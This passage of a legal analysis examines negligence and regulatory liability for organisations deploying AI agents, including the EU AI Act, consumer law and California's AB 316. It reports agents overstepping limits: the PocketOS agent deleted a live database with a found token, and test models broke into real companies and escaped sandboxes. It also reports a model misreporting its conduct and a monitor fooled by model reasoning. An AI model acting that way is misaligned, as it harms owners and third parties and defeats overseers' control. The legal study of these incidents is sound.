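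AI agents are likely to put more strain on executives than on firms. A firm remains responsible for its obligations however its agent came to make a mistake, but an executive's position depends on what counts as reasonable supervision of an agent that may make thousands of decisions a day. There is little past practice to help settle that question.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act puts duties directly on organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the developer. They must keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months.

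A deployer that leaves a high-risk agent entirely unsupervised therefore breaks article 26 even if the agent harms nobody. But the article does not generally require a person to approve every decision. A hospital might comply by appointing a trained radiologist who monitors the agent's performance and can switch it off, even if the radiologist never sees most of the scans.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date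 would probably apply to the agent in the hospital case.

The office agent in the server case is probably not high-risk, because fetching files is not one of the listed uses. The chlorine agent's status is less clear. Article 26 would cover it if it counted as a safety component of certain regulated equipment, or of critical infrastructure such as a water supply, but not merely because chlorine is dangerous.

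### Agents that deal with consumers

According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for an AI agent that serves its customers "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA published the guidance in March 2026 alongside a broader policy paper on agents and consumers, according to *Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm TLT.

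Consumer law places its duties on the business itself, so nobody has to show that the AI agent committed a wrong of its own. If a shop's agent tells customers that they cannot return faulty goods, the shop has misled them. The shop's liability resembles vicarious liability, which courts will not apply to software, but it has a different legal basis.

A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would impose duties of care and loyalty, which users could not waive, on companies that supply AI agents to consumers. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June 2026, and his office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes agents that owe a duty of loyalty to their users. Forkast, a news site, reports that he introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5051 on July 21. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

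A ban on waivers would stop a supplier from using its terms of service to escape these duties, but it would not settle who pays for every mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, says the bill leaves open who is liable when, for example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The duties would be owed to users, so they would not obviously help a stranger such as the cloud provider in the server case.

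### Who can enforce these rules

| Rule | Who enforces it | Whether an injured person can sue on it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule 11 | The court, sometimes at an opponent's request | No, but an opponent may recover legal costs | A process: reasonable inquiry before signing |
| English lawyers' duties to the court | The court and professional regulators | No, but an opponent may recover wasted costs | Mainly a process: checking sources |
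| UK financial outsourcing rules | Financial regulators | Usually through whichever other rule the firm broke | Depends on that other rule |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, article 28 | Financial regulators | The Act itself provides no claim for damages | Mainly a process: managing suppliers |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | National authorities | The Act itself provides no claim for damages | A process: oversight, monitoring and logs |
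| UK consumer law | The CMA and other public bodies | Consumers can sue on some of the rules | Often a result, such as not misleading customers |
| AI AGENT Act bill | The Federal Trade Commission, through civil penalties | Unclear | Care and loyalty towards the user |

Many of these rules exist to punish or deter and do little to compensate. In *Lexos* the fines went to the court. Rule 11 did not allow the judge to make the lawyers pay Overstock's legal fees because she had raised the matter herself. Other courts have made lawyers pay the people they inconvenienced. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

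The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets private individuals sue UK financial firms for losses caused by breaches of many FCA rules, although not the Consumer Duty. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. The CMA can now find that a business has broken consumer law without first going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* confirms that these CMA powers extend to what AI agents do.

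### Using a breach as evidence of negligence

Someone who cannot sue on a rule directly may still be able to use it in a negligence claim. In many US states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the claimant. Other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut it, which is why the second driver with bad brakes still had a chance to avoid liability.

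Breaking a professional rule usually has a weaker effect. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, a violation does not in itself give anyone a right to sue, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. A client who lost a case because of invented citations could use the violation as evidence against the lawyer.

When someone breaches a statute, English courts first ask whether Parliament meant to let people sue for the breach itself. If it did not, the breach is not automatically negligence, but the rule can still help to show what a reasonable person would have done. In 2013 Parliament removed the right to sue directly for breaches of most workplace safety regulations, but injured employees still cite them as evidence of the precautions a careful employer takes. A worker at the chlorine plant could do the same if the company had ignored regulations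 on storing dangerous gas.

The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm, which can be difficult when a rule requires only a process. Suppose the hospital case happens in Ireland, a common law country in the EU, after article 26 starts to apply to medical devices. The hospital has appointed nobody to oversee the agent, so it is in breach, and the patient is the kind of person the rule protects. But the hospital can argue that a properly appointed overseer would have monitored the agent's general performance and never looked at her scan. Her claim would be stronger if monitoring would have revealed that the agent kept missing tumours like hers.

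A failure to keep logs cannot have caused the agent to miss the tumour, but it may make it impossible to find out why the agent missed it. A court might then apply the *Keefe* principle and judge the patient's evidence benevolently.

Complying with a rule is not a complete defence to negligence. Regulators usually set minimum standards for a whole class of systems, while a court asks what was reasonable for a particular deployer. A hospital that met every requirement of article 26 could still be negligent if it knew that its agent performed badly on a certain type of scan and kept using it for those scans without review.

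## Negligent entrustment, selection and supervision of an AI agent

A hospital that keeps using an agent it knows to be bad at certain scans is careless in how it delegates. People have long been liable at common law for such carelessness, for instance when they lend a car to a drunk friend. These claims concern the defendant's own fault, so it matters less that software cannot commit a tort. But the claimant has to prove that fault, which she would not have to do under vicarious liability.

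### A loaded gun

The classic case is *Dixon v Bell* (1816). Bell had left a loaded gun at his lodgings and sent his servant, a girl of 13 or 14, to fetch it, with a note asking the landlord to remove the priming, the powder that sets off the main charge. The landlord did so and told the girl. She later pointed the gun at Dixon's young son in play and pulled the trigger. It went off, and the boy lost an eye and two teeth. Lord Ellenborough held Bell liable because Bell had loaded the gun and should have made it harmless.

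Lord Ellenborough said more about the state of the gun than about the girl, although lawyers usually cite the case as a warning against giving guns to children. Bell took a precaution that might have worked, but he did not have the gun unloaded, which certainly would have. A deployer makes a similar choice if it tells an agent not to delete anything but leaves it able to do so.

English courts treat negligent entrustment as ordinary negligence, while American courts recognise it as a separate claim, mostly in cases about cars. Under section 308 of the second Restatement of Torts, someone who controls a thing or an activity is negligent if they let another person use it or carry it on when they know or should know that this person is likely to create an unreasonable risk. Section 390 covers people who supply a chattel to someone likely to misuse it "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise".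 Under the more general section 19 of the third Restatement, a defendant can be careless because its conduct foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's improper conduct.

In a typical negligent entrustment claim, the claimant must show that the defendant let an unfit person use something, knew or should have known that the person was unfit, and so caused the harm. Many states also require proof that the person was negligent while using it.

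The sections differ on what the supplier must know. Section 390 applies if the supplier knows or has "reason to know" of the danger, which in the Restatement's terminology means that the supplier already has facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. Section 308 uses "should know", which can include a duty to find out. A deployer that never read the developer's warnings would therefore prefer a court to apply section 390.

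### Choosing and supervising people

Under section 411 of the second Restatement, anyone who hires a contractor for physically risky work must take reasonable care to find a competent and careful one. English law has a similar rule. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the Court of Appeal held a club liable to a volunteer injured at its fireworks display, because it had not taken reasonable care to choose a competent and insured display team.

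Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling employees and other legal agents. The claim can succeed even if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job, when the principal usually isn't vicariously liable. That would help a claimant suing a deployer whose AI agent had mined cryptocurrency outside its assigned task.

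The claim may also cover financial losses. Ramakrishnan discusses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party. The majority did so because the bank allegedly knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial.

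### Fitting the rules to software

A deployer may entrust an agent with a vehicle, a bank account, a database, or the passwords and other credentials for them. Section 390 fits the vehicle best because it covers only chattels and physical harm, including damage to property. Section 308 is more useful for the others because it also covers activities, such as making payments or maintaining a database.

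Both sections assume that the user is another person, which an AI agent is not. Section 307 of the same Restatement avoids this problem by making it negligent to use an instrumentality, "whether a human being or a thing", if one knows or should know that it is incompetent, inappropriate or defective enough to create an unreasonable risk. A claimant can therefore argue that the agent was an unsuitable tool, using much the same evidence, without having to prove that the agent itself was negligent, which would be impossible for software.

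Gabison and Xian apply negligent selection and supervision directly to AI agents. On their account, a company that carelessly picks an agent is liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks other agents to do parts of the task, a claim about those later choices is more likely to be for negligent supervision.

Whether an agent is fit depends on its task and what it has access to. An agent that writes good code may still be unfit to hold a password that lets it delete a company's records. A more capable agent can be more dangerous, because it can find more ways around an obstacle. The deployer therefore needs to know how the agent behaves when it gets stuck, as well as how often it succeeds.

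### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

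The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to do destructive things without permission. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He wrote that the hosting company, Railway, gave no warning of this and offered no way to limit a token's access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. He conceded that the process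 for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

A claim against PocketOS would more naturally concern negligent supervision than negligent entrustment, because PocketOS never meant the agent to have the token. Similarly, a car owner who leaves the keys where a child finds them may be negligent, but has not usually entrusted the car to the child. PocketOS's clients would probably rely first on their contracts, since their losses were financial.

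PocketOS could fairly say that Railway's design misled it about the token. It would have more trouble explaining why its only usable backup was three months old, since that is a risk with or without AI. Crane also complained that Cursor had a record of similar failures, including one in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after a user told it to stop. If he knew of that record beforehand, it would count against PocketOS as well as Cursor. Later deployers have even less excuse for relying on written rules alone, because the story spread widely.

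### When models under test broke into real companies

Cybersecurity tests in 2026 provide more evidence of what agents may do. The developer in these tests was also the deployer, running its own model for its own purposes, so it knew far more about the model than an ordinary customer would.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left them connected. In one incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and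 ran. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

OpenAI and Meta each reported a similar incident in a test that Irregular ran. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In an August 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

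The contractor, Irregular, appears to be an independent business, so a developer would not ordinarily be liable for Irregular's carelessness, but it could still be liable for its own. Each of the Claude models was instructed to break into a computer and lacked the usual safeguards against hacking, so it was very important to isolate the test environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests live or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

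A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described "a failure of operational security" and said that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. These statements would help a claimant. US federal courts generally do not allow evidence of precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule would not necessarily exclude an admission about what could have been done beforehand. Most courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own precautions, so someone suing a different deployer could cite Anthropic's later changes to show what was feasible.

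OpenAI's other incident raises the question of when a company knows what its employees know. In July, its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May and use an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Even if a court did not attribute the team's knowledge to OpenAI, it could find the company careless for failing to pass the information on.

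### System cards as evidence of knowledge

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how the model performed and misbehaved in tests. Anthropic reported in September that it had used earlier system cards to describe milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents. For example, one model had searched for users' credentials, and another had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business.

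A system card is strong evidence against the developer that wrote it. Its weight against a deployer depends on whether a reasonable organisation in the deployer's position would have read it. A chemical company putting an agent in charge of chlorine should read the card or hire someone who can. A small firm buying an office assistant might reasonably rely on a summary from the supplier. Using system cards as evidence also gives developers a reason to disclose less.

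The cards have limits as warnings. Anthropic acknowledged that its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It also thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A deployer could cite both points to argue that it had no reason to expect a break-in. But a claimant usually needs to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not how bad it would be. The PocketOS agent was not told to attack anything, yet it got past an obstacle by using a credential it had not been given.

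Buying the latest model does not remove the problem. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautioned that the simulated results might not carry over to the real world. Even so, a deployer that had seen those figures could not easily claim to have thought the newer models were safe to leave unsupervised with powerful credentials.

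### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A claimant may know that an agent did something outrageous but be unable to say what anyone should have done differently. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for such cases. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge would let the case go to the jury, which could find the developer negligent without expert evidence or further proof of fault. This is not strict liability, because the jury could also find for the developer.

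Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One covers harmful behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

Many US states already have a similar rule for defective products. The proposal also resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. An English case from 1865 is an example, in which bags of sugar fell from a warehouse onto a customs officer. English judges now decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury, so they can draw the inference themselves.

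One of Ramakrishnan's reasons is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Much of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside experts used to work for them or depend on them for access to their models. This reason is weaker in claims against deployers. For example, a patient does not need a machine learning expert to prove that a hospital removed the doctor who used to check the scans.

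He designed the doctrine for developers, and it is harder to justify against deployers. If an office agent breaks into a server, the break-in does not show whether the developer trained it badly, the deployer gave it too much access, or both. The Supreme Court of California faced a comparable difficulty in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him, so the court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what they had done. A court could ask the same of the developer and the deployer, but later courts have mostly been reluctant to extend *Ybarra* beyond similar medical cases.

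Gabison and Xian suggest that when a system is complex or opaque, courts may infer carelessness so readily that negligence in effect becomes strict liability. To prevent this, courts would have to give real weight to a deployer's evidence that it took sensible precautions.

### What reasonable supervision could require

The most reliable precaution is to limit what the agent can do. If the agent's token had worked only for web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete PocketOS's database. Crane drew this lesson himself, writing that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". But to limit an agent this way, the deployer has to know what each credential allows, which Crane did not.

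A deployer can require approval for irreversible actions through a step that the agent cannot complete on its own. It can also make those actions reversible. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route, which protects customers even if nobody notices the mistake immediately.

Logs show what an agent did, but they prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time. In July, Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, but the earliest incident dated from April. Relying on the agent's own explanation is also unwise. Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the data and received what he called a confession. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when questioned about its conduct, so a court should put more weight on the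 log than on the agent's explanation.

A deployer also needs a way to stop the agent during a task. Anthropic now uses an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic monitors can fail. Anthropic found in testing that another kind, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

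How much supervision the law requires is open to dispute, partly because supervision costs money. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the Learned Hand test, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose an office agent takes 10,000 actions a month, one action in 100,000 causes £50,000 of harm to other people, and having a person review an action beforehand costs £2. The expected harm is £5,000 a month and reviewing every action would cost £20,000, so the test does not require it. But if 100 of the actions are irreversible and account for £4,500 of the expected harm, reviewing only those would cost £200. Even if the reviewers caught only half the mistakes, they would prevent £2,250 of harm a month, so it would be negligent not to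 review those actions.

Real deployers rarely have such figures, because the technology changes quickly and a new version of an agent may behave differently from the one that produced the record. Each side can therefore choose a probability that suits its case. Gabison and Xian avoid false precision by comparing tasks. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday, because its mistakes could do more harm.

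People also disagree about how much to expect of the deployer and how much of the developer. Herbosch thinks that the developer is usually best placed to make an agent safe, and that users should be responsible to the extent that they can make informed decisions. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should not be able to put all the blame on its developer. That seems right, as long as deployers cannot reduce their responsibility by choosing not to learn about the risks.

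Crane argued that PocketOS had followed industry recommendations by using a leading model and giving it explicit safety rules. Following common practice helps a defendant but does not prove that it took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios. Judge Hand wrote in the opinion that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new precaution.

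### The three cases

In the hospital case, the patient could argue that the hospital chose or supervised the agent badly. The claim about choice is hard to win if the agent had a good record. Even if the hospital skipped tests it should have run, she must show that they would have revealed a problem, and the Singapore neighbours lost on that point. Her claim about supervision is stronger because no clinician looked at her scan before the hospital sent her home, which a court would probably find careless under present medical practice. She should win if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour.

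The hospital might reply that it only needed to check a sample of scans, because the agent is more accurate than its doctors. If a court agreed, the patient would have the same trouble proving causation as with a breach of the EU AI Act, because her scan might well not have been in the sample.

The server case is harder to decide because the firm told its agent to ask before any sensitive action, but by mid-2026 it should have known that agents sometimes fail to follow such instructions. If the product offered an enforced approval step and the firm left it switched off, a court could well find the firm negligent. If the firm had used all the product's safeguards, it would have a good defence, because an ordinary office cannot be expected to build its own.

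Even if the firm was negligent, the provider may not recover much. English courts would probably reject its claim because its loss is mainly financial. An American court might be more receptive after *Moore*, but the bank in that case allegedly had warning about a particular employee. Ramakrishnan also notes that tort law does not generally compensate a database owner for the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing. The strangers' claims are harder still because identity thieves, not the agent, took their money.

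The chlorine case is the easiest for the claimants. The residents suffered physical injuries, and anyone would foresee that gas might escape if a valve opened at the wrong time. A shut-off that works independently of the agent and an operator able to intervene would each cost little compared with the harm of poisoning a town. If the company had neither, it was almost certainly negligent, however good the agent's record was.

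### When the deployer chose and supervised well

Suppose instead that the chemical company tested the agent for a year, restricted it to a few valves, kept an operator on duty and installed an independent shut-off. The agent then opens a valve in circumstances nobody had thought to test, and gas reaches the town before the shut-off closes. The company has not been careless, so the residents cannot succeed in negligence.

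If a human operator had carelessly opened the valve, the company would have been vicariously liable, however well it had selected and supervised the operator. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. It is not adequate for the residents, who can recover only if the developer was careless or the law makes the company pay without proof of fault.

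## The defence that the agent acted on its own or unforeseeably

A deployer facing a negligence claim may argue that the agent made its own decision, so the agent and not the deployer caused the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts and legislatures have been unreceptive to the first argument. The second is much stronger, because a claimant in negligence normally has to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

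### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees.

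The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity seems to have been the tribunal's, though press reports attributed it to the airline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), another analysis of the same bill, quotes the relevant passage. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

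Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not merely because the chatbot was wrong. His decision does not bind any court, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since an airline that printed the wrong policy in a leaflet could not defend itself by blaming the leaflet.

### Google's AI summaries

A German court took a similar view of software that writes its own text. Google shows an AI-generated summary above many of its search results. In January 2026, searches for a certain company name plus the German word for a scam returned summaries linking two Munich publishing companies with fraud and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete suggested that search. The publishers said the AI had confused them with other businesses.

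On May 28, 2026, in LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that its search engine only displayed other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only if it ignored a warning about an obvious violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that it did so because the summaries use their own words, they contain claims that appear in no source, and people harmed by such claims would otherwise have no remedy.

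The law is not settled. Google said it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after that decision, a Berlin court reached the opposite result, rejecting trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker. The Berlin court thought that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites, and that Google only provides the technical framework.

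In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that a business may be liable for defamation if it uses AI to publish statements to the public, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

Most deployers would find Google's argument harder to make. Google could point to websites written by other people, whereas nobody outside the chemical company had any part in opening the chlorine valve. But the Munich ruling does not help a claimant prove negligence, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which German courts can grant even if the defendant was not at fault. A claim for damages would normally require fault.

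### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI broadly enough to cover the agents in all three test cases.

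The defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The drafting is slightly odd because defendants have to prove affirmative defences, while claimants normally have to prove causation and foreseeability. But the legislature clearly meant to let defendants contest both.

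The bill did not contain these exceptions at first. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a theoretical defence, which nobody appeared to have used in California. But TechNet had some reason to worry, because the committee's analysis also quoted another committee's prediction that defendants would argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

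In June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee disagreed, because claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still respond. The legislature later added exceptions to the bill for those three subjects. A Californian deployer can therefore still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

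The statute mainly affects deployers that have been careless. If one person carelessly creates a danger and another freely decides to exploit it, American courts sometimes treat the second person's decision as a "superseding cause", which relieves the first person of liability. Under AB 316, a careless deployer cannot argue that its software's decision was such a cause. This may not change many results, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

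A deployer may argue to a jury that no reasonable firm would have expected an AI office assistant to break into a server, but it may not argue that the assistant is therefore to blame. Judges may find this distinction awkward to apply because the same log of the agent's actions could support either argument. The judge would probably have to let the jury see the log and explain what they may use it for.

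Under a statute Utah passed in 2024, a business that breaks one of the consumer protection laws that a state agency enforces cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. AB 316 is broader because it covers private lawsuits over any kind of harm.

Federal law could override both statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so AB 316 would stop applying only if Congress overrode it or a court found that it conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. Even then, a Californian deployer would gain little unless the state's courts accepted the argument that an AI agent is responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* found remarkable.

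### Whether the agent's decision breaks the chain of causation

England has no equivalent of AB 316, so an English court would treat the agent's autonomy as a question of causation. Another person's deliberate act can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields, a law firm, reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the Taskforce compares developers whose systems other people misuse to knife manufacturers. A manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker chose to use the knife that way.

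When the AI itself makes the harmful choice, the Taskforce prefers to compare it with a child. As Mandagere explains, a child's act does not usually break the chain of causation, even if it was deliberate and voluntary. In the old case of *Dixon v Bell*, a servant girl chose to point a gun and pull the trigger, but Bell still had to pay because he had left it loaded.

An agent's capability is a poor reason to release the deployer, even though a court is more likely to hold a child responsible the more the child understands. A deployer might argue from this that a highly capable agent is more like an adult. But the law lets an adult's choice break the chain of causation partly because the adult can answer for it. The injured person can sue the attacker who used the knife but can't sue an agent, however capable it becomes.

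Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable in such cases unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A deployer may also benefit from a lack of evidence, since the Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce sees possible "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove that an autonomous system caused the harm.

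### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing how it happens

Whether a defendant could foresee something depends on how it is described, and IMDA's working group separated three descriptions. A defendant owes a duty of care only if it could foresee some risk of harm to the claimant. The type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, must also be foreseeable. How the harm came about generally need not be, as with the ricocheting masonry in Singapore.

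The leading case on the manner of harm is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open and unattended, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and suffered severe burns. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but not that a lamp would explode. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of burns was enough for liability, because the boy had suffered the type of injury that the workers should have guarded against.

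The distinction between type and manner can be very fine. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later, the heat caused a reaction in the cover that nobody then knew was possible, and the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, treating the eruption as a different kind of accident even though a splash would have caused the same burns. Deployers would like courts to follow *Doughty* whenever an agent does something new.

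Some of the Singapore lawyers thought that an agent's unpredictability mostly affects how harm happens rather than what type of harm it is, which would leave the deployer liable. They gave the example of a company that uses an agent to trade. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other people's accounts, but it would foresee that the agent might lose money through bad trades, so financial loss is a foreseeable type of harm.

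That example is too simple, because bad trades lose the company's or its clients' money, while theft hurts strangers. In the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because harm to her was not foreseeable. The owners of the raided accounts would have to show that the company should have foreseen harm to people like them, which is harder than showing that it should have foreseen a loss to somebody.

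The group also accepted that more general and autonomous agents may cause unforeseeable types of harm. Existing law may then hold nobody liable, and legislators would have to decide whether the victim should bear the loss.

### Where the Singapore lawyers disagreed

The group tested these rules on the hypothetical that the server case is drawn from. Alice, the consumer, has told her assistant agent to ask before any high-impact action, as the firm did in the server case. The supplier warns in its terms that the agent may act unexpectedly, and the terms make users responsible for what it does. Bookings for the class Alice wants to join open at midnight. The agent notes in its written reasoning that breaking into the cloud provider's server is a high-impact action and that it would normally ask her first. It goes ahead without asking because she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

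Most members agreed that Alice and each company involved could foresee that their carelessness might harm outsiders. They were less sure that anyone owed the cloud provider or the strangers a duty of care, because such a duty might extend to the whole world. One possible answer was that companies should have the people affected in mind, because they intend their agents to be used at scale and often have to fix security flaws after release. The group thought such a duty would still need limits.

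Foreseeability caused more disagreement. One view was that a break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that handles daily errands. Another was that everybody knows agents do unexpected things, so unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. Some members added that autonomy is a design choice, and that someone who gives an agent a web browser and lets it work alone may be accepting the risk of what it does.

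The idea that the unexpected is foreseeable goes too far if it means that every harm is foreseeable. New medicines and machines also do unexpected things, and courts still ask what type of harm a reasonable person would have anticipated. The group's paper makes much the same point. Unless the claimant can name a defined type of harm, foreseeability is likely to remain an obstacle. Claimants can now name one, because agents broke into real companies' systems in the testing incidents of 2026.

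The agent's written reasoning suggests that a clearer instruction from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent understood the one it had and overrode it. That would help Alice if the provider argued that she had instructed the agent badly. It would also count against a deployer that relied on instructions as its main safeguard, because it suggests that the safeguard was useless. The group also warned that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect why a model acted as it did.

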